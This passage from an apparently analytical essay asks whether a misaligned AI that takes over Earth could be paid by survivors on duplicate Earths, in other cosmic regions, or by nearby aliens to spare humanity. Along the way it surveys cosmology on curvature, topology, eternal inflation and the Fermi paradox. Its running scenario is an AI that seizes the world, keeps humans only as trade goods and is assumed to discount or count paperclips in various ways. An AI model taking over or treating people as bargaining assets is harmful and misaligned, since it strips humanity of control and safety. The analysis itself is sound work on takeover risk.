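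If many-worlds is true and space is also infinite, both quantum branches and duplicate Earths exist. Having both doesn't help the trade, because survivors make up the same share of each.

### Why recent duplicates share our fate

Garriga and Vilenkin consider all the civilizations whose history is identical to ours up to the present. Their futures differ, and every possible future occurs among them in proportion to its probability. The share that survives AI is therefore the probability of survival given the exact state of the world now, as it is for quantum branches that split off today. A failure that is robust across those branches is equally robust across the duplicate civilizations.

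Suppose that 10^30 duplicate Earths matched ours until yesterday, and that survival from then on required 40 even-odds events all to go the right way. About 9 × 10^17 of these Earths would survive and become rich civilizations, but practically all the others would fall to a misaligned AI, leaving each survivor with about 1.1 trillion lost Earths to pay for. If sparing humanity takes one part in 100 million of an AI's resources, each survivor would have to pay about 11,000 times everything it owns. At one part in a trillion, it would still have to pay about 110% of what it owns.

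Duplicates that diverged from Earth earlier vary more, as older quantum branches do. If 1% of the planets whose history matched ours until 1900 survive, they can easily pay to have the other 99% spared. These planets are also much more common than duplicates that diverged recently, because almost every planet that matched Earth until 1900 has since diverged. But Soares's doubts that the share is as high as 1% apply to these planets too.

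Whether humanity survives on many duplicate Earths depends largely on how closely a planet must match ours to count as a duplicate. Suppose a company has just trained a powerful AI and nobody has yet found out whether its goals are dangerous. The machine's internal numbers already determine the answer, so it is the same in every branch that splits off now and on every planet that matches ours atom by atom. But on other planets, people have the same memories and records while the unexamined machine contains different numbers, and some of those machines may be safe. Duplicates that match us only in what people know can therefore differ in any accident of history that nobody has yet noticed. (On the many-worlds view, older branches that happen to have the same records would differ in the same way.) If humanity's failure depends on such an accident, there may be plenty of survivors who share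 our memories, but there won't be many if it depends on the mathematics of alignment.

### What measurements of curvature can settle

Whether duplicate Earths exist depends on the size of space. The usual evidence that space is infinite is that it is very nearly flat. Cosmologists describe its curvature with a number, Ω_K. If Ω_K is zero, space is flat and follows the geometry taught in school. If it is negative, space is closed, which means it curves back on itself like the surface of a sphere and is finite. If it is positive, space is open and curves like a saddle. Flat and open spaces are infinite in their simplest forms.

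When analysed alone, the Planck satellite's 2018 map of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, gave some evidence that space is closed. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) calls Planck the historical outlier and links its result to a known oddity in how strongly matter appears to have bent that light.

Newer data slightly favour open space instead. Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, combined the microwave background with distances from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies and quasars. They found Ω_K = 0.0021 ± 0.0011, or 0.0022 ± 0.0010 with supernovae added. This is about two standard deviations from zero, which they regard as consistent with flatness. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), which used the South Pole Telescope's measurements of how matter bends the background light, reports the same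 value when it adds the DESI distances.

Other analyses give similar results. In the telescope's *SPT-3G D1* (2025) results, the background light alone was compatible with flatness, but adding DESI data produced a preference for open space of 2 to 3 standard deviations, depending on which background data were used. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) found a preference of 2.4 standard deviations, which falls below 2 when the Planck data are analysed in another way. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) used a method that assumes less about how the universe expanded, and its three main combinations of data all favoured open space.

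These results all rely on DESI, so they are not independent. The DESI data also imply slightly less matter in the universe than the background light does, and in these fits less matter goes with a more positive Ω_K. The 2026 *SPT-3G D1* analysis says that a shift towards open space is therefore expected. The hint of curvature may result from this disagreement between the data sets.

Better instruments will not settle the matter if space is close enough to flat. In *The cosmic variance of Omega*, Waterhouse and Zibin (2008) calculated that no observer can measure the curvature parameter Ω_K to better than about 0.000015, because the part of the universe anyone can see may differ slightly from the whole. In *Spatial curvature endgame*, Leonard, Bull and Allison (2016) put the practical limit at about 0.0001 and forecast that the next generation of experiments would be ten times less precise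 than that without strong assumptions about dark energy.

A closed universe with Ω_K = −0.000015 would have roughly two and a half million times the volume of the observable universe. No measurement of curvature could reliably distinguish it from an infinite universe, yet it would be far too small to contain a duplicate Earth.

In *How flat can you get?* (2009), Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk used observational data to estimate the probability that space is infinite at between 67% and 98%, depending on their prior assumptions. They also found that if space is closed, it should contain at least about five regions the size of the observable universe. *Applications of Bayesian model averaging to the curvature and size* (2011) raised this minimum to about 251 by averaging over the possible geometries, though much of the increase came from the weight given to flat models. Both calculations predate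 the DESI data and treat a flat universe as infinite.

### Flat space can be finite

Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026), in *The Topology of the Universe*, call it a long-standing misconception that curvature settles whether space is infinite. In some old video games, a spaceship that flies off the right side of the screen comes back on the left. The screen is flat and the ship never hits a boundary, yet the screen is finite. Three-dimensional space could be like this too. Flat space can take 18 forms, including the one that never connects back to itself, and several of them are finite in every direction. Negatively curved ("open") space can also be finite, in infinitely many forms. Einstein's equations describe how space curves from place to place, but they give little or no help in choosing between these forms.

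A universe that closed up in only one or two directions would still have infinite volume, and so room for duplicates. Only a universe that closed up in all three directions would be too small.

If space closes up on a small enough scale, light from the same place can reach us by more than one route, and the same pattern of hot and cold spots should appear around two different circles in the microwave background. Searches have found no such pair, so the nearest repeated image of our own position, which cosmologists call a clone, must be at least about 98.5% as far away as the diameter of the sphere the background light comes from. The Planck team extended this limit to about 103% for a few forms of space. Copi and colleagues estimate that a full analysis of existing data could reach 105% in general, and that the planned LiteBIRD satellite might reach 120%.

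A clone of this kind would be no use as a trading partner because, despite the name, it is a second view of the same Earth, with the same people and the same AI.

The searches also test only loops that pass through our own position. Elsewhere the shortest loop could be much shorter, by a factor of six in some forms of flat space. In 2003, Tegmark wrote that observations had seriously challenged universes that loop back on themselves. Copi and colleagues more cautiously say that the data exclude only some forms, some sizes and some positions for the observer. If the universe closes up on a scale far larger than we can see, they think it unlikely that anyone will ever find out.

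### Objections to infinite repetition

Soler Gil and Alfonseca argue that history need not repeat, even in an infinite universe. They point out that Ellis and Brundrit used classical physics, in which the possible histories form a larger infinity than the planets do, so every planet could have a unique history. They also calculate that the probability of two histories being nearly identical is zero, because the histories close to a given one fill a finite volume in an infinite space of possibilities. They further argue that small differences grow over time, so similar histories must diverge.

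The first point rules out a guarantee of exact repetition, but the trade doesn't need exactness. There are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than draws in any infinite sequence, but infinitely many random draws will fall within a thousandth of any number one picks. The second calculation works only if every part of an infinite space of possibilities is equally likely, and no probability distribution can have that property. The calculation would also give zero probability to even one history close to ours. Drifting apart makes long matches rare but not impossible. Two people tossing coins will soon get different results, but among enough pairs, some will agree for a thousand tosses.

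They object that Garriga and Vilenkin's argument depends on several doubtful assumptions all being true. It divides space into cells, uses a disputed formulation of quantum mechanics, and sets aside the extreme densities found in black holes and at the Big Bang. They add that the expansion of the universe might keep increasing the number of possible histories. Some of these objections don't apply. Garriga and Vilenkin start counting after the universe became transparent, which leaves out the Big Bang, and they stop at the present, so expansion has had only a finite time to add histories. Their arguments from entropy and from minds don't use the cells at all. But they admit that their reasoning is "far from being a rigorous proof".

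The hardest objection to answer is that matter might not fill space beyond the observable universe, even if space is infinite. Tegmark replies that the universe looks more uniform at larger scales. The mass inside a sphere varies by about as much as its average when the radius is some 30 million light-years, by about 1% at a billion light-years, and by about one part in 100,000 at the edge of what we can see. He concludes that galaxies fill space far beyond that edge. Soler Gil and Alfonseca prefer to stay agnostic about whether the pattern extends to infinity, and the measurements cannot refute them. Ellis and Brundrit assumed that space is infinite, whereas Garriga and Vilenkin derive it from eternal inflation, so their conclusion depends on that theory.

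Aguirre and Tegmark also mention arguments from physics that a universe with a permanent cosmological constant, the simplest explanation of the accelerating expansion, may have only a finite number of degrees of freedom. Its apparently infinite space might then not contain infinitely many independent regions. They say that how this fits with eternal inflation is an open issue.

### If space is finite but very large

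The trade doesn't require an infinite universe. A finite universe much wider than 10^(10^115) metres would still contain vast numbers of duplicates, with outcomes in almost exactly the quantum proportions. Aguirre and Tegmark give the example of 10^1000 copies of an experiment, a small number compared with what inflation can produce. The frequencies of the outcomes would then match the quantum probabilities to 100 decimal places, except in a part of the wavefunction far too small to matter.

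In a smaller universe, the copies most like us disappear first. There might be many planets that matched Earth until life appeared, a few that matched until the first humans, and none that matched until 1900. Or there might be some recent duplicates, but too few for any to have been lucky. In the example with 40 coin flips, we would need about a trillion recent duplicates to expect one survivor.

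A universe two and a half million times the volume of the observable one would contain no duplicate of human history, so any other civilizations in it would be alien. At Tegmark's minimum of 10^20 habitable planets in each observable region, it would have about 2.5 × 10^26 such planets. On average, fewer than one of them would match a given sequence of 88 coin flips, and which chromosomes two children inherit from their parents depends on 92 such flips.

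An AI deciding whether to spare humanity wouldn't know which kind of universe it was in. It would give up resources by sparing humanity in any case, but would be paid only if the payers existed. If it thought this 67% likely, the lower end of the 2009 estimate, it would want about one and a half times the usual payment. At 98%, it would want 2% more than usual. Uncertainty about the size of space therefore matters much less to the trade than a shortage of survivors, which raised the required payment by a factor of a trillion in the example with 40 coin flips.

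## Inflationary multiverses and how to weigh infinitely many partners

The infinite space in Garriga and Vilenkin's argument comes from eternal inflation, the theory that rapid cosmic expansion always continues somewhere and keeps producing new regions like ours. If the theory is right, duplicate Earths would exist even if the curvature of space is too small to measure, and regions with different constants of physics may exist too. But there would also be infinitely many payers and infinitely many lost worlds, so the payers' share of the weight, *p* in the budget condition, would have no definite value until somebody chose a way of counting.

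### Why inflation would never end

Inflation is a burst of accelerating expansion that most cosmologists place just before the hot, dense state usually called the Big Bang. In one version, the cause is a false vacuum, a temporarily stable state of space that holds a great deal of energy. The false vacuum decays at random, as radioactive atoms do. Where it decays, inflation stops and the energy turns into hot matter. The rest keeps expanding, much faster than it decays.

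Guth, one of the theory's inventors, gives a simplified example in *Eternal inflation and its implications*. A region of false vacuum triples in size, and a third of it decays into a local universe, which Guth calls a pocket universe. The other two thirds form two regions, each as large as the original. In the next step these produce two more local universes and leave four inflating regions, and the process continues forever. Any given spot almost certainly stops inflating eventually, yet the total inflating volume keeps growing.

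Inflation can also be eternal without a false vacuum. Here a field gradually loses energy, like a ball rolling down a hill, and inflation stops near the bottom. Quantum fluctuations sometimes knock the field back up. Each time expansion stretches lengths by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), one region becomes about 20 independent ones. If the field in each new region has more than a one-in-20 chance of ending up higher than it started, the number of inflating regions grows and the process never stops.

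*Eternal Inflation, past and future* (Aguirre 2007) explains how a pocket universe can be finite from outside and infinite from inside. A pocket that forms by decay starts as a tiny bubble whose wall spreads at nearly the speed of light. By an outside clock, the pocket is always finite and still growing. People inside measure time from the end of inflation where they live, and by the outside clock inflation ends later in places further from the centre. Their "moment of the Big Bang" therefore includes places that the wall reaches only in the far future by the outside clock. Because the wall never stops, their space is infinite. Relativity permits either way of dividing spacetime into moments.

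*A Note on Infinities in Eternal Inflation* (2010) questions whether an actual infinity could arise in a finite time from a finite beginning. Aguirre and Tegmark argue that even when bubbles collide, an infinite connected region always remains inside. In the simplest models that region has open geometry, so the hint of open space in the DESI data has the sign these models predict. But further inflation inside the bubble could have made the curvature too small to measure, so a measurement of zero would not count against the theory.

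Different pockets may have different physics. In string theory, an unconfirmed theory that unites gravity with quantum mechanics, empty space can settle into perhaps 10^1000 long-lived states. The deepest laws are the same in all of them, but particle masses and other apparent constants differ. Because eternal inflation never ends, it can produce pockets in very many of these states.

### The evidence and the critics

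Nobody has observed another pocket universe. In *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, Janssen (2026) calls the multiverse an unverified hypothesis but says it relies mostly on well-tested physics.

Part of the case for an inflationary multiverse is the evidence for inflation itself. The oldest light in the universe has the same temperature in every direction to one part in 100,000. Guth notes that without inflation, signals would have needed to travel at 100 times the speed of light to even out the temperature in time. The universe's near-flatness is just as hard to explain without inflation, because the density of matter one second after the Big Bang had to match a critical value to one part in 10^15.

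The other part concerns the cosmological constant, which is about 120 orders of magnitude smaller than physicists would expect. In 1987 Steven Weinberg calculated how large it could be without preventing galaxies from forming. If it varies between pockets, observers will exist only in pockets below that limit, and probably not far below it. Astronomers later measured a value about a hundred times smaller than the limit. In *Making predictions in the multiverse*, Freivogel (2011) considers this the most persuasive evidence that the constants vary.

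Guth believes that essentially all models of inflation are eternal. Aguirre agrees that most single-field models seem to be, but admits that the general arguments are "fairly hand-wavy" and that some two-field models are not eternal. He also reports the physicist Neil Turok's objection that the calculations behind eternal inflation violate basic principles such as energy conservation. Aguirre thinks the objection applies at most to the version with the rolling field, because physicists understand the decay of a false vacuum much better.

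Paul Steinhardt, who first noticed that inflation could be eternal, now argues that a theory with a multiverse cannot make specific predictions and that cosmologists should replace it. *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025) replies that inflation is still unfinished and that a complete version might predict no multiverse. Such a version would answer Steinhardt's objection, but it would not provide the trading partners. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) still regards inflation as the dominant account of the early universe but lists the infinities of eternal inflation among its problems.

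Some string theorists conjecture that their theory forbids the energy landscapes that eternal inflation usually needs. *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Swampland* (2025) collects these arguments and models that may survive them. In one model, inflation multiplies lengths by *e* more than 400 times, so it looks eternal from inside, and then ends. If inflation stopped at 400, the universe would have countless aliens, but only enough planets for one to match by chance the chromosomes of a few dozen children, so it would contain no duplicate of human history. *Eternal Inflation in Swampy Landscapes* (2019) argues that new inflating regions form even under the conjectured limits, sometimes hidden behind the horizons of black holes.

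The most relevant objection comes from collapse theories, which are one way for many-worlds to be false. Piccirilli, León and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking Eternal Inflation* that the usual reasoning mistakes quantum uncertainty for real random jolts to the field. Collapse theories, however, contain real jolts, which could make inflation eternal again. The researchers so adjusted the rate of collapse as to suppress fluctuations on the largest scales, and found that the result still fits the Planck satellite's 2018 data. This makes their model possible, but they chose the adjustment to stop eternal inflation, and other collapse theories need not include it. The model also covers only a rolling field, not the decay of a false vacuum. Someone who gives up many-worlds for a collapse theory may therefore lose the inflationary partners too, but not necessarily.

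### What other pockets would add

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, lists inflation and string theory among the reasons to expect very advanced civilizations elsewhere. He notes that some might have capabilities that the physics of our universe rules out. They might also have more resources, which would make it easier for them to pay the AI.

The cosmological constant affects how many resources a civilization can gather, because accelerating expansion carries galaxies out of reach. If the constant were a hundredth of ours and nothing else changed, a rough calculation suggests that a civilization setting out when matter was as thinly spread as it is today could reach about 140 times as much matter as one setting out from here now. But Weinberg's argument treats all small values as equally common, so pockets with a constant that small or smaller are about a hundred times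 rarer than pockets with a constant anywhere up to ours. The two effects almost cancel, and for much smaller constants the rarity outweighs the extra matter.

Other constants might also permit other kinds of life, including species more patient or more cautious than humans, but an infinite space with our own constants already contains every species that our physics allows. Unfamiliar physics might make fast computers harder to build and give a civilization more time to prepare. But the mathematics of alignment, and any difficulty that comes from it, would be the same in every pocket.

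### Infinity divided by infinity

Suppose there are infinitely many payers and infinitely many lost worlds. If a list alternates between them, about half the entries up to any point are payers. The same worlds can be rearranged so that two lost worlds follow each payer. Every world still appears exactly once, because neither kind runs out, but the payers' share is now a third. If 999,999,999 lost worlds follow each payer, the payers' share is one billionth.

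Guth makes the same point with whole numbers. Half of them seem to be odd, but if they are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, two thirds do. The order of the worlds likewise determines whether the trade is possible. If sparing humanity costs an AI one part in 100 million, payers in the alternating list can easily afford it, but payers in the last list would need ten times what they own, even though both lists contain the same worlds.

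Cosmologists call this the measure problem. It is less troublesome within one pocket, where one can count the worlds inside a sphere and let the sphere grow. If each region's history is random and independent of the others, the share of worlds that survive converges to the probability of survival. Claims about what proportion of duplicate Earths survive rely on this way of counting. There is no similarly natural order for counting worlds across pockets. Guth points out that observers can even disagree about which of two pockets formed first.

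*Inflationary Models and Connections to Particle Physics* has a toy model in which the choice of counting rule determines whether old civilizations matter. One pocket forms at the first step, two at the second and four at the third, and the number of new pockets keeps doubling. Each pocket lasts for many steps, and its population stays the same throughout. If we count everybody who has lived before some date and then move that date towards infinity, almost everybody lives in a young pocket, because half of all pockets are new at any given time. People are instead spread evenly over all ages if we count everybody who ever lives in the pockets that formed before the date, including those who live after it.

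The model is meant to show when a typical being lives, but it also applies to payment. Suppose an AI spares its makers when its pocket has a certain age, and the payer makes paperclips when its own pocket is *k* steps older. If we count events before a date, each step of delay halves the payment's weight, so a paperclip from the payer counts 2^−*k* as much as one the AI gave up, whereas if we count whole pockets, both count equally.

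### Old payers under two cosmic clocks

The proper-time cutoff, seemingly the obvious choice, counts events before a set time on ordinary clocks that start together and spread out as space expands. False vacuum grows so fast that Guth estimates the number of pockets multiplies by e^(10^37) every second. Nearly all the civilizations counted are therefore among the earliest their pockets could have produced. Under this rule, it would be extraordinarily unlikely that any civilization in our pocket was even one second more advanced than ours. Guth remarks that this might explain why nobody has heard from aliens, but he thinks it more plausible that the rule is wrong.

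This is the youngness paradox, and astronomers can check one of its consequences. De Simone, Guth and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure*, calculate that observers who evolved a billion years faster than we did would have about e^(10^60) times as much space. They would measure the cosmic background radiation at 2.9 degrees above absolute zero, where we measure 2.73. We should be among them unless such fast evolution is almost inconceivably rare. *Inflationary paradigm after Planck 2013* (2013) concludes that observations rule out the proper-time cutoff.

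De Simone and colleagues measure time by the expansion of space instead of in seconds. One unit passes each time lengths stretch by a factor of *e*, which takes a tiny fraction of a second in a false vacuum and billions of years here. Under this scale-factor cutoff, regions that inflate fast no longer gain an advantage, and observers who take a billion years longer to evolve lose only a fifth of their weight.

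Guth and Vanchurin (2011), in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, worked out how such rules affect delayed payments. In their thought experiment, a coin toss decides which of two people sleeps for a minute and which for an hour. If the multiverse expands greatly between the two wake-up times, far more people are waking from short naps than from long ones at any moment, so a sleeper who wakes should bet on the short nap. An hour after the toss, when both are awake, the odds are even again. Their general rule for bets that pay off at different times is to discount later payoffs as if the interest rate were the multiverse's expansion rate.

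They don't discuss trade with an AI, but their results carry over to it. Neither clock changes the share of survivors among worlds of the same age, so neither helps if the outcome is quantum-robust. The clocks affect only the value of a payment that comes later than the sacrifice it rewards. The table applies De Simone and colleagues' growth rates to such delays, assuming that our cosmological constant is permanent.

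| Delay before payment | Proper-time cutoff divides its weight by | Scale-factor cutoff divides its weight by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about e^(10^51) | barely more than 1 |
| 1 billion years | about e^(10^60) | about 1.2 |
| 10 billion years | about e^(10^61) | about 6.5 |
| 100 billion years | about e^(10^62) | about 30 million |

Under the proper-time cutoff, old and rich payers count for almost nothing. But an AI that discounted the future like this would not care about conquering galaxies either, since that would also come later. Under the scale-factor cutoff, a payer that has spent ten billion years growing rich counts for about a seventh of its usual weight, and one that waits 100 billion years counts for almost nothing. The AI's own distant galaxies lose value in the same way, so a payer is at no relative disadvantage if it spends its resources about as early as the AI would have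 used its own. The AI's loss from sparing humanity hardly changes. Delaying all its plans by a year would lose it about one part in five billion of their value, which happens to be close to Ord's figure for the share of galaxies it would lose for good.

The scale-factor cutoff also has problems. Freivogel objects that its results depend on the detailed motion of matter around our galaxy, where space is no longer expanding, and he sees signs that it wrongly predicts a negative cosmological constant. Boltzmann brains are a problem for any such rule. These are observers with false memories that arise by chance in empty space after the stars have died, and if they outnumber ordinary observers, we should expect to be among them. *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2008) finds that they can be rare under this cutoff, but only under certain assumptions about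 the other possible states of space.

Freivogel's other surviving candidate counts only events within a single causal diamond, the region that could both receive signals from one observer's path and send signals to it. He expects that new results could soon rule out both candidates. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) and Janssen still describe the measure problem as unsolved.

### An AI that wants infinitely many paperclips

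A cosmologist's rule for making predictions need not be an AI's rule for deciding what matters. Guth and Vanchurin stress that someone could accept their probabilities and still care as much about old age as about youth. So even if physicists solved the measure problem, the AI's goals would still have to include a rule for handling infinities.

Suppose an AI wants the total number of paperclips to be as large as possible. An infinite universe full of duplicate Earths already contains infinitely many, so adding ten planets' worth would not change the total. Nick Bostrom's "Infinite Ethics" describes the moral version of this problem. If the world already contains infinite good and bad, no finite act seems to make it better or worse. Offering the paperclip AI more paperclips would give it no reason to spare humanity, but it would also have had no reason to take over the world to make them.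 An AI that did take over for that purpose presumably has goals that avoid the problem, and whether it would accept a trade depends on how they avoid it.

The AI might care about density, the average number of paperclips per unit of volume in an ever larger sphere. One planet doesn't change that average, so an AI that considers only its own effects would again have no reason to do anything. But if it sees itself as choosing a policy for all the AIs that reason as it does, its choice affects infinitely many planets spread throughout space and changes the average, as does the payers' policy. The original bargain then works, with *p* as the share of survivors in a typical large volume. This repair suits the trade best, although it still requires a cutoff across different pockets.

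Discounting by distance ruins the trade with duplicates. If a paperclip lost half its value to an AI with every trillion light-years of distance, the AI would still value every galaxy it could reach almost fully. But duplicate Earths are so much further away that anything they could offer would be worth practically nothing to it. Only nearby partners would still matter. Discounting by time does less harm if the rate is mild and the payers don't wait too long.

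Another way to get a finite total is to weight each place by the length of its shortest description, halving the weight for every extra bit. An AI could use the same weighting to judge whether it is in a simulation. A particular planet in a vast universe needs a very long description, but so does Earth if the description starts from the laws of physics and not from the AI's location. If survivors and lost worlds had equally long descriptions, their total weights would be in proportion to their numbers, and the AI would still have a reason to trade. A civilization with an unusually short description would count for more than its size suggests.

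Finally, the AI might care only about the part of the universe it can affect. Its total is then finite, and paperclips made anywhere else are worthless to it. Matolcsi's simulations, which seemed unnecessary when the AI cared about paperclips everywhere, become important again, because a simulated AI that passes the test receives the ten planets itself. This could still persuade an AI with local goals, as long as those goals cover planets outside the simulation.

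Nobody knows which of these a misaligned AI would end up with. Its makers did not intend its goals, and its training may never have tested how those goals apply to an infinite universe.

### Whether the two multiverses are the same

Physicists, including Janssen, usually treat inflationary pockets and quantum branches as different. In *Quantum Mechanics, Gravity, and the Multiverse* (2012), Nomura argues that they are the same, and that this also solves the measure problem. Bousso and Susskind made a similar proposal in *The Multiverse Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2011).

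Part of the motivation comes from black holes. Freivogel explains that physicists got wrong answers about them by describing both sides of the horizon at once, and many concluded that a description should cover only what a single observer could in principle probe. Aguirre reports that some go further and regard everything beyond an observer's horizon as another description of what lies within it. The other pockets would then be different ways that one region could have turned out, each with a quantum weight, rather than distant places. Aguirre doubts that this lets us ignore the larger space, since nobody would try to understand the Sun using only what lies within five light-minutes of Earth. *Are there really many worlds in the "Many-worlds interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics?* (2020) says that the proposed identity has yet to be confirmed.

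If the proposal is right, treating quantum branches and inflationary regions as separate supplies of partners counts the same civilizations twice. Nobody would need to choose between cosmic clocks, because *p* would be the quantum weight of the surviving branches, which Soares thinks is hopelessly small. But the proposal fails if many-worlds is false, because it assumes that quantum branches are real. Whether other pockets exist would then depend on inflation alone.

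## Aliens close enough to buy humans from the AI

An AI that cares only about the part of the universe it can affect has no use for paperclips on a duplicate Earth, but it could still trade with anyone it meets. Suppose a misaligned AI takes over the Earth and spreads from galaxy to galaxy. After perhaps a billion years, its probes meet a civilization strong enough to hold its own region of space. The two can exchange messages, inspect each other's goods and negotiate, so if the AI has kept some humans and the aliens want them, it can sell them to the aliens.

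Soares calls this "sale to local aliens". In his example, in the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, surviving humans ask every AI they meet whether it saved a copy of its makers, and offer a star in exchange for them. The humans can then revive the makers and perhaps give them a second star to live on. An AI that foresees such buyers has a reason to save its makers long before it meets one. Soares expects these sales to matter far more to people's fate after a takeover than anything distant trading partners do.

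Keeping humans to sell to aliens is an ordinary investment, which is worthwhile if the chance of finding a buyer, multiplied by the expected price, is more than the cost. It doesn't require acausal reasoning. The AI doesn't have to predict a civilization it will never see, use updateless decision theory, or decide how to count infinitely many paperclips. The aliens don't have to guess what the AI wants, because it can tell them. Nor does the trade depend on whether many-worlds is true.

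The price would have to be much higher than a star to make up for the delay from sparing humans. A year's delay loses an AI without neighbours about one part in five billion of what it could reach, so one star makes up for less than a tenth of a millisecond. But the delay is long past by the time a buyer turns up, so an AI offered a star would do better to accept it than refuse, however much it gave up to keep the humans. It has some bargaining power as the only seller of the original humans, so the price should fall between what they are then worth to the AI and what they are worth to the buyer. However, an AI that expects the buyer to bargain hard won't give up much to keep the humans in the first place.

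A generous buyer might repay the original cost in full to encourage AIs to be merciful. But those AIs made their choice before they met the buyer, so its generosity could have influenced them only if they predicted it, which would be acausal trade again. The purely commercial version works best for whatever the AI can save at almost no cost.

### Whether there are any neighbours

Nobody has found any sign of another civilization, although the universe contains an enormous number of planets. Many people find this puzzling and call it the Fermi paradox. Researchers usually estimate the number of civilizations with the Drake equation, which multiplies the number of stars by a series of factors, such as the chance that a planet has life and the chance that life becomes intelligent.

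Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the Fermi paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor in an estimate of how many civilizations exist. They illustrate this with nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the nine averages gives a one-in-a-billion chance of a civilization at any given star, or about a hundred civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. An empty galaxy seems practically impossible on that estimate. But if all nine factors are drawn at random many times, about a fifth of the galaxies are empty, because a few very small factors can make the whole product tiny. The average is high only because a minority of draws produce huge numbers of civilizations.

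The real uncertainties are much larger than in this example. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord modelled the chemical and genetic steps that lead to life, and found that some factors are currently uncertain by many orders of magnitude. After accounting for the lack of any sign of aliens, they put the chance that we are alone in our galaxy at between 53% and 99.6%, and in the observable universe at between 39% and 85%. The ranges come from different ways of choosing the distributions and different assumptions about how easily we would notice aliens.

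So the chance that the observable universe contains another civilization is between 15% and 61%. But most of that volume is too far away for a meeting. Anything leaving Earth now can travel at most about 16.5 billion light-years, and the same limit applies to aliens heading towards us, so an AI from Earth could meet them only if they started less than about 33 billion light-years away. A sphere of that radius holds a little over a third of the observable universe. Because the number of civilizations is uncertain by many orders of magnitude, cutting the volume to a third hardly changes the odds that it contains at least one. However, the most distant meetings would take many billions of years, and slower travel would rule them out.

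Prantzos (2020) argues in *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox* that users of the Drake equation pay too little attention to how long civilizations last. Prantzos simulated civilizations that expand through our galaxy for as long as they can travel in space and then disappear. In this model, the chance of direct contact is the share of the galaxy's volume that they occupy together. Short-lived civilizations each reach only a small region. The galaxy could therefore have had many that never met, and an AI that spread through it would find mostly ruins.

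### Expanding civilizations

A model by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues gives much better odds of a meeting. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) starts from the fact that humans seem to have appeared surprisingly early. Suppose life must pass through several very unlikely stages, called hard steps, before it can produce a civilization. The chance that a planet has completed *n* hard steps by time *t* then grows as *t*^*n*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilization. Many stars will last far more than ten times as long as the Sun, so most civilizations should arise around old stars in the distant future.

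Hanson and colleagues suggest that some aliens, which they call grabby, prevent those later civilizations from arising. Grabby aliens spread at a common speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, and disappear only if other grabby aliens displace them. No new civilization can arise inside their territory, so a species like ours has to appear early, before they fill the universe.

The model has three parameters: the rate at which grabby civilizations appear, the speed at which they expand, and a power that comes from the number of hard steps. We can roughly estimate the power from the history of life on Earth. We can estimate the rate if we assume that our date is typical of the dates at which such civilizations begin. The speed must be high because we see no aliens, and we would have time to see slower ones coming.

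On these assumptions, grabby aliens already control 40–50% of the universe, though light from their territory hasn't reached us. Each civilization will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet aliens in about 200 million to 2 billion years. An AI from Earth would get at most about a thousandth of the galaxies it could have reached if there were no aliens, but it would almost certainly have neighbours.

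This result depends on humans being early. We would not be early if there were few hard steps and planets around long-lived stars are mostly uninhabitable, because then we would not expect many civilizations to arise after ours. Hanson and colleagues consider these strong assumptions, though nobody knows whether they are true. The argument also treats our date as a random draw from the dates of all civilizations. Someone who rejects that assumption has no reason to think our early arrival is evidence of aliens, and is left with the odds from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*.

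Another criticism is that an expanding civilization might not be easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) agrees that the grabby model limits how densely such civilizations can be spaced, but says that they could spread without visibly transforming whole galaxies. If so, an empty sky is no evidence that aliens expand fast, and it is weaker evidence about how near the closest ones are. Slower expansion would postpone the meeting and give more civilizations time to arise in between.

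Civilizations that stay on their home planets would be poor customers even if they were common, because an expanding AI could take what they owned. On the grabby model, they are also rare. Unless fewer than about one in 10,000 of them ever starts to expand, we shouldn't expect even one other to have existed in our galaxy. The buyers would have to be expanding civilizations, probably millions of light-years away or more.

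### The neighbour may be another misaligned AI

A civilization able to hold a million galaxies has probably built advanced AI and may have lost control of it. Its territory would then belong to an AI with its own goals and no particular interest in humans. Hanson's model estimates how often expanding civilizations appear, but not whether the species that founded them are still in control.

In Matolcsi's comment section, Greenblatt guessed that about half of all resources end up under the control of evolved life. He also used a conservative figure of 1% for the sake of argument. Soares was sceptical that humans manage even that, but he didn't mind assuming it for evolved life in general.

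Either figure may be enough, because an AI in a crowded universe would have many neighbours. If civilizations are scattered at random and all start expanding at about the same date and at the same speed, each eventually borders about 15 others. The table shows the chance that at least one of 15 neighbours is a buyer, and how much a single buyer would have to pay to make the investment worthwhile.

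| Share of neighbours that would buy | Chance of at least one buyer | Payment needed, as a multiple of the AI's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 1 |
| 10% | 79% | 1.3 |
| 1% | 14% | 7 |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 67 |

If the AI also thought there was only a 15% chance that it had any neighbours, the payment in each row would have to be nearly seven times as large. In the 1% row, it would be about 48 times the cost. If the AI and the buyer had territories of similar size, the buyer would pay about one part in 20 billion for something that cost the AI one part in a trillion. That is well within Greenblatt's suggested budget of one part in 10 million.

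The calculation treats the neighbours' fates as independent, which they may not be. If alignment is so hard mathematically that nearly every species fails at it, all 15 neighbours are likely to be misaligned AIs. If humans fail because of their institutions, we learn little about how aliens fare. Greenblatt thinks more competent aliens might well exist even if every species like ours fails.

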